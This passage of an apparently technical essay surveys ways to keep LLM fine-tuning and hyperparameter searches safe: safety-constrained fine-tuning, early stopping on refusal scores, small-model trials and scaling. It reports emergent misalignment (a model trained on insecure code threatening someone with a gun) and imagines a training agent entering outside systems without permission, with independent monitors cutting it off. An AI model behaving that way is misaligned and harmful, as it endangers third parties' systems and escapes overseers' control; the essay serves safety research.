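| Proton accelerator | New magnet strengths and a measurement | The machine and its users | Usually, by restarting the beam | Almost at once | The current settings |
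| Brain stimulation | A new setting in a patient | The patient | Not always | At once for tremor, perhaps after weeks for mood | A setting the patient is known to tolerate |
| Live service | A new version serving customers | Customers | Not for answers already given | At once for errors, later for bad advice | The version in production |
| Agent trained with tools | Attempts at tasks | Owners of any system it can reach | The weights yes, its actions often not | Sometimes only after the action | A policy with very limited access |
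| Offline fine-tuning | A training run and a test | Nobody outside the company | Yes, by deleting the model | After the safety test | A very low learning rate, if the starting model is safe |

Starting from something safe and expanding from there also suits hyperparameter optimisation well, since most companies have an earlier model or recipe that they trust and can reasonably begin with small changes to it. They can also use warning limits like the accelerator's. A company that needs a refusal rate of 90% could run its search with a floor of 92%, so that a model slightly below 92% would still be acceptable.

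The smoothness assumption is more doubtful for fine-tuning. Kirschner and colleagues say their kernel is appropriate when changing a setting by less than about 10% of its range does not suddenly push a signal to a critical level. They could meet this condition because people who knew the machine helped choose the ranges. Nobody knows fine-tuning that well yet, as the conflicting results on epochs show.

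Model training also mostly lacks an immediate danger signal. An accelerator's monitors measure what causes damage, and the protection system can act on their readings during a trial. A company usually learns a model's refusal rate only after training, so in this respect a training run is more like psychiatric stimulation than a drone flight.

The company can copy its model, try the recipe on a smaller one, or stop the training run and delete the result, whereas a doctor cannot test a setting on a copy of the patient. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez reserve the term "safety constraint" for cases where the evaluation itself does serious damage, such as breaking equipment or killing someone. By that definition, the company's refusal floor is not a safety constraint while its trials stay offline, and a constrained search can handle it.

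Agents that use tools during training are the exception, because copying their weights does not copy the world they act on. The accelerator is the best example to follow for these agents, more for its protection system than for its search algorithm. The researchers started with a weak beam, and a separate mechanism could stop it if the surrogate model was wrong, as it may have been in the run that stopped after 110 trials. The equivalent for an agent is to start with very limited access and an independent monitor that can cut it off. Without these safeguards, a developer would be relying on the surrogate model alone to protect other people's systems, which neither the quadrotor nor the accelerator results support.

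## Keeping a run safe by constraining, stopping or shrinking it

Besides choosing each configuration cautiously, a developer can protect people from a bad trial by limiting how much safety the model loses during training, stopping the run when a safety score falls, or trying the configuration on a smaller model or in a shorter run first. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from fine-tuning, so it is closer to the company's problem than results from drones and accelerators.

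### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the loss on the new task, which doesn't measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A common remedy adds a safety loss, averaged over examples that pair a harmful prompt with a good answer. But this average can barely change even when the model gets much worse on a few examples. If 95% of the examples are unchanged and the good answer to each of the others becomes 63% less likely, the average rises by only 0.05.

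Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of examples that get worse. For each example, they compare the current model with the model before fine-tuning:

Δᵢ = log p₀(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the good answer to prompt xᵢ, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, and p is its probability under the current model. Δᵢ may exceed a tolerance τ in at most a share α of the examples. The main experiments set α to 5% and τ to 0.1, so at least 95% of the good answers must keep at least about 90% of their original probability.

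The trouble with counting violations is that the count moves in jumps. An example counts as 0 until it crosses the tolerance and then as 1, so a small change in the weights usually has no effect on the count and gives training no direction to follow. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the jump with a ramp of slope b:

g = average of max(0, 1 + b(Δᵢ − τ)) − α

Training must keep g at or below zero. The ramp is never lower than the count, so a model that meets this condition also meets the original one. When b is 10, an example with a Δᵢ of 0.05 counts as half a violation, and one with a Δᵢ of 0.3 counts as three.

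Before each update, the method checks whether the ordinary step, −∇L, would raise g too quickly. If not, it takes that step unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest correction that solves the problem:

step = −∇L − λ∇g, with λ = (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖²

The setting κ controls how fast the run may approach the limit. In the experiments, κ is one divided by the learning rate, which lets a single step reach the limit but not cross it. For example, if g is −0.01 and the ordinary step would raise it by 0.03, the correction cancels 0.02 of the rise.

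This guarantee requires exact values of g and its gradient, but in the experiments both were estimated at each step from ten safety examples. One example with a Δᵢ of 0.05 is enough to use up the whole 5% allowance in a batch of ten, so the estimate varies a lot from step to step and violations can be missed. The researchers suggest adding a margin.

The chosen settings also weaken the case for counting. With τ at 0.1 and b at 10, the ramp is 10Δᵢ for every example that has got worse and zero for the others. The condition then limits the average degradation to 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. This limit is strict, but it is still on an average, and all the examples that have got worse have the same weight in the correction, however bad they are.

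### Preserving the safety of the starting model

The experiments used three models, and the fine-tuning data were deliberately harmful. Each model first learned from 5,000 safe answers. It then trained for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, half of them from an ordinary task and half of them harmful questions with harmful answers. A classifier judged the finished model's answers to 700 new harmful prompts. The results for school mathematics, averaged over three random seeds, were:

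| Model | Harmful answers before fine-tuning (%) | After ordinary fine-tuning (%) | After constrained fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, constrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0 | 63.7 | 36.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6 | 68.1 | 54.8 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 35.5 | 26.8 |

The constraint kept all three models about as safe as they had been at the start. On two easier tasks, sorting film reviews and news stories, it did the same and lowered accuracy by at most about five points. On mathematics, the smaller Qwen model lost more than half of the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning gave it. Even when only 5% of the training examples were harmful, that model reached 39.5% accuracy with the constraint and 66.5% without it.

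None of these models would have met the company's 90% floor at any point. The constraint compares a model with its own starting point, so it preserves the starting level of safety even when that level is low. The preliminary safety training had made two of the models less safe than their released versions. For Llama, the share of harmful answers had risen from 55.3% to 78.6%, and the constraint then held it there.

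Safety was also harder to preserve when the starting model was safer. The researchers started with a version of the smaller Qwen model that gave harmful answers to only 20.4% of the prompts, and constrained fine-tuning raised that share to between 34.7% and 37.8%, depending on the task. They think the likelihood of a fixed set of good answers doesn't fully capture this model's extra safety, and that τ may need to be tighter for it.

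The method therefore adds hyperparameters (τ, α, b and κ) to a search that already has several. Varying the first three made little difference in one test on film reviews, where the share of harmful answers stayed between 30% and 35%. The method also takes about twice as long per training step.

### A separate limit for every example

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, go further and set a limit for each example. In their safety experiment, the model must refuse every harmful prompt in the training data with a high enough probability, and every harmless prompt with a low enough one. Within those limits, it should stay as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe model. These limits are absolute, unlike Entesari and Fazlyab's constraint, so they are more like the company's floor.

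Each example has its own penalty weight λᵢ, which rises while the example violates its limit and falls when there is room to spare. The training loss for an example is essentially

task loss + w · max(0, ℓᵢ − ε + λᵢ/(2w))²

where ℓᵢ is the example's safety loss, ε its limit and w the strength of the penalty. An ordinary constraint on the average has one λ for all examples, so it pushes as hard on prompts the model already refuses as on those it answers.

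In the worst 5% of test examples, the average violation was 0.09 with separate limits and 0.31 with a limit on the average. The model trained with separate limits refused all the harmful prompts in one held-out set, and its win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell by 5%. With the other methods, reaching the same refusal rate lowered the win rate by 9%.

The limits may be impossible to meet for some examples, perhaps because they are mislabelled, so the researchers also tried a version that can loosen individual limits in return for a penalty. The size of the penalty is another hyperparameter, and it has a large effect. A classifier judged 96% of answers harmless with no loosening, 77% with a penalty of 20, and 60% with a penalty of 10. A company using this version would have to tune the penalty, and some of the trials could be unsafe.

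### Why the safety examples matter

Both methods depend on the examples that define safety. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much safety a model loses when fine-tuning includes a penalty for that loss. A stronger penalty shrinks one part of the bound, but no penalty removes the other parts, which depend on how far the safety examples differ from those in the model's original safety training. A stronger penalty can also reduce what the model learns, particularly when the safety examples and the task use similar prompts but call for different answers.

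The experiment's results agree with the theory, but it used general instructions instead of harmful prompts, so it tested how well a model kept its earlier training, not whether the model refused harmful prompts.

They also analyse a method that needs no safety examples and instead keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the starting model. The safety loss can then rise by at most that distance times a limit on the loss's slope. SafeOpt uses the same idea but measures distance between configurations instead of weights. In the experiment, the weight limit preserved safety well but restricted learning more than the penalty did.

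A penalty of fixed strength may also suit one task but not another. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* found that the range of workable strengths was fairly wide for programming but narrow for mathematics, and that the ranges for some tasks barely overlapped.

Unlike a safe search, a constraint inside training can act on every update and so protect the intermediate models as well as the finished one. It also doesn't require predicting how safe an untried configuration will be. But it controls the probability of chosen answers, while the company's floor applies to the answers the model writes. The company would still need its refusal test, because including a constraint in the run wouldn't guarantee that E would pass.

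### Stopping runs that perform poorly

Many tuning programs already stop runs early to save computing time. The best-known method is successive halving. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example with 81 configurations. The program trains each one for, say, one unit, keeps the best third and gives each of those three times its previous budget, repeating this until one is left. The whole search takes 405 units even when every round starts from scratch, while training all 81 to the end would take 6,561 units.

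The weakness is that a configuration that starts slowly may be the best in the end. *Hyperband* (2016) addresses this by running several versions of the search, ranging from one with many candidates and short first runs to one with a few candidates and long first runs.

Both methods rank runs by validation loss and stop the worst ones. In the company's search, that ranking would be the wrong one for safety. If the five models ranked the same by accuracy after one epoch as at the end, keeping the best two would discard A, B and C and continue D and E. Farzaneh and Simeone point out that these methods do not guarantee the reliability of the configuration they select.

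Ranking runs by refusals would not fix this, because successive halving keeps a preset share of the runs and discards the rest, regardless of how many are safe.

### A rule for stopping on safety

A safety stop has to compare each run with the floor. At every check, the run may continue only if

measured score − measurement error − largest fall before the next check ≥ h

This is SafeOpt's test for a new configuration, with training steps in place of the distance between configurations. The largest fall is as hard to know as the slope limit. The company also needs a saved copy of the model from the last check it passed, so it can return to that version.

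How often to check depends on the data. The same study of fine-tuning measured how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests as training went on:

| Training data | Start (%) | 5 epochs (%) | 10 epochs (%) | 20 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1.5 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| Database queries | 1.5 | 28.5 | 36.4 | 45.0 |
| Harmful answers | 1.5 | 95.5 | 97.6 | 100 |

In the mathematics run, a check every five epochs would have given the company two models above its 90% floor before the run fell below it. In the database query run, the model would already have been 18 points below the floor at the first check. Anyone who used the mathematics run to predict a fall of about 6 points between checks would have been badly wrong about the other two runs.

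The best evidence for early stopping comes from Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. When asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed, a model trained on secure code ended the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code threatened the other person with a gun.

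They saved copies of the model throughout training and looked for the last one that was not significantly worse than a matching model trained on secure code. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task at that point. It had learned at least 90% in five of these runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

These results suggest that stopping early can have little downside, but the test was lenient. It treats a model as safe until the data show otherwise, the reverse of learn-then-test, so later copies would have passed a smaller or noisier test. The researchers also chose the stopping points after the runs had finished. For one Qwen model, the last safe copy came at step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with another, so a stopping point from an earlier run could be far too late. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*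 (2025) reports that harmfulness scores differ between random seeds even with the same data and settings, and this noise would make it harder still to decide when to stop.

A cautious configuration can sometimes achieve much of the same effect. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't save copies of GPT-4o during training, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the original value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

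### When the harm comes before the warning

In offline fine-tuning, a late stop wastes only computing time. But when an agent acts on outside systems while it trains, stopping prevents harm only if the score falls before the harm occurs. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks between checks, and just after one check it starts entering systems without permission in 1% of them. It will enter about ten before the next check finds the problem. More frequent checks reduce this number but can't bring it to zero if the first bad action is also the first sign of trouble. The check itself can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

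Stopping a run works better when there is an early sign of danger, such as the quadrotor's rotation speed. Without one, a safety score measured at intervals can only supplement a monitor that blocks individual actions.

### Learning from cheaper trials

Making most trials small also reduces the damage from a bad one. In multi-fidelity search, each configuration has versions that take different amounts of compute, such as a small and a large model, or one epoch and ten. *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2023) explains that one surrogate model learns from all the versions, and the acquisition function chooses the version as well as the configuration. The method in *A General Framework for Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) favours the trials that give the most information across all versions.

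*Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (2023) describes a search that ran computationally light simulations in batches of 96 alongside three heavy ones. It needed one seventh of the computation of a search with heavy simulations alone. A search that mixes the two typically relies on light trials at first and uses heavier ones as it gets close to the best configuration.

How useful a smaller trial is for judging safety depends on how strongly its result correlates with that of the full trial. Suppose the company's surrogate model starts with a standard deviation of 6 points for the large model's refusal rate. After an exact result from a small model, with correlation r, the standard deviation is 6√(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 2.6 points, and one of 0.5 only to 5.2. With β at 1.96 and a correlation of 0.9, the surrogate model would have to predict a refusal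 rate of at least 95.1% for the lower bound to reach 90%. With a correlation of 0.5, it would have to predict more than 100%, so no result from the small model could show on its own that a configuration was safe.

Low-fidelity trials, such as simulations, are more useful when the search already has some full-fidelity results nearby. *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2023) shows that simulation data can then enlarge the safe set even if they correlate only slightly with the full-fidelity results. *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) introduces SafeSlope, an extension of SafeOpt that finds the best configuration sooner when the low-fidelity version is a good approximation. SafeSlope keeps SafeOpt's safety guarantee, but with a lower probability. If the user overestimates the correlation, the confidence bounds will be too narrow, just as they are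 with a kernel that is too smooth.

### Whether small models predict the safety of large ones

For the largest models, even a few full trials may be unaffordable. Farzaneh and Simeone note that developers then usually rely on scaling laws, which are curves fitted to results from models of several sizes. A typical one has the form

loss = a + b · N^(−c)

where N is the number of weights and a, b and c come from the smaller models. Extending the curve predicts the loss of a larger model, on the same kind of assumption that OpenAI made with the smaller runs before its held run.

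There is little reason to expect safety to follow a smooth curve as models grow, even if prediction error does. *SSP-Bench* (2026) tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The share of unsafe answers was 6.2% at 1 billion weights, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. Only the two smaller models would meet a floor of 90% safe answers. A straight line through the first two results, plotted against the logarithm of size, predicts 10.5% at 12 billion, about five points too low. A line through the second and third predicts 20.8% at 27 billion, about six points too high.

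The larger models also failed differently, often giving an ethical warning and then the harmful content in full. A keyword count could mistake such a response for a refusal, and a company that checked its evaluator only on the small models might not have noticed.

Some problems may not appear in small models. Only two of the 12 open models Schreiber and Goldstein tested became misaligned with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Seven showed no significant effect with either seed. This suggests a size threshold, but two models are too few to locate it, and the base version of one of them, with the same 671 billion weights, was misaligned with only one seed.

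The effect of model size also varies in direction, so a company can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster, but the reverse was probably true of Gemma 2. In Entesari and Fazlyab's mathematics test, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers by 29 percentage points for the smaller Qwen model and 13 for the larger one.

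Short runs have the same weakness as small models. DeepSeek-V3.1 still looked safe after 8 of its 40 training steps but ended up with the largest loss of alignment among the open models, so a search based on eight-step runs would have missed this loss.

A small model could still be a good guide if the learning rates that are safest for it are also safest for the large model, even if the two models' refusal rates differ. Comparisons of model size don't show whether this is true. The company could test it by training the large model at two or three learning rates that it has good reason to think are safe, and checking whether they rank in the same order of safety as they do for the small model.

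### When to combine these methods with a safe search

These methods make a safe search even less necessary for offline fine-tuning. Small trials can rule out hopeless settings, and regular checks make it possible to stop bad runs early. The company can train D, stop once refusals fall below 90%, and test the last saved copy that passed.

Combining small trials with a safe search makes sense when the small trials can run in isolation and the large ones cannot. A developer could tune an agent's training on a small model in a simulated environment, where violations harm nobody, and use a safe search only for the few large runs that interact with outside systems. The first safe configuration should still come from the large model, because those are the runs that could hurt someone.

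Adding a constraint to training could make more of those configurations feasible, giving the search more to choose from. If the constraint kept every configuration above the floor, the search would not need to be cautious. Experiments so far have not come close to this. The constrained models either started out unsafe or started out safer and then lost much of their advantage.
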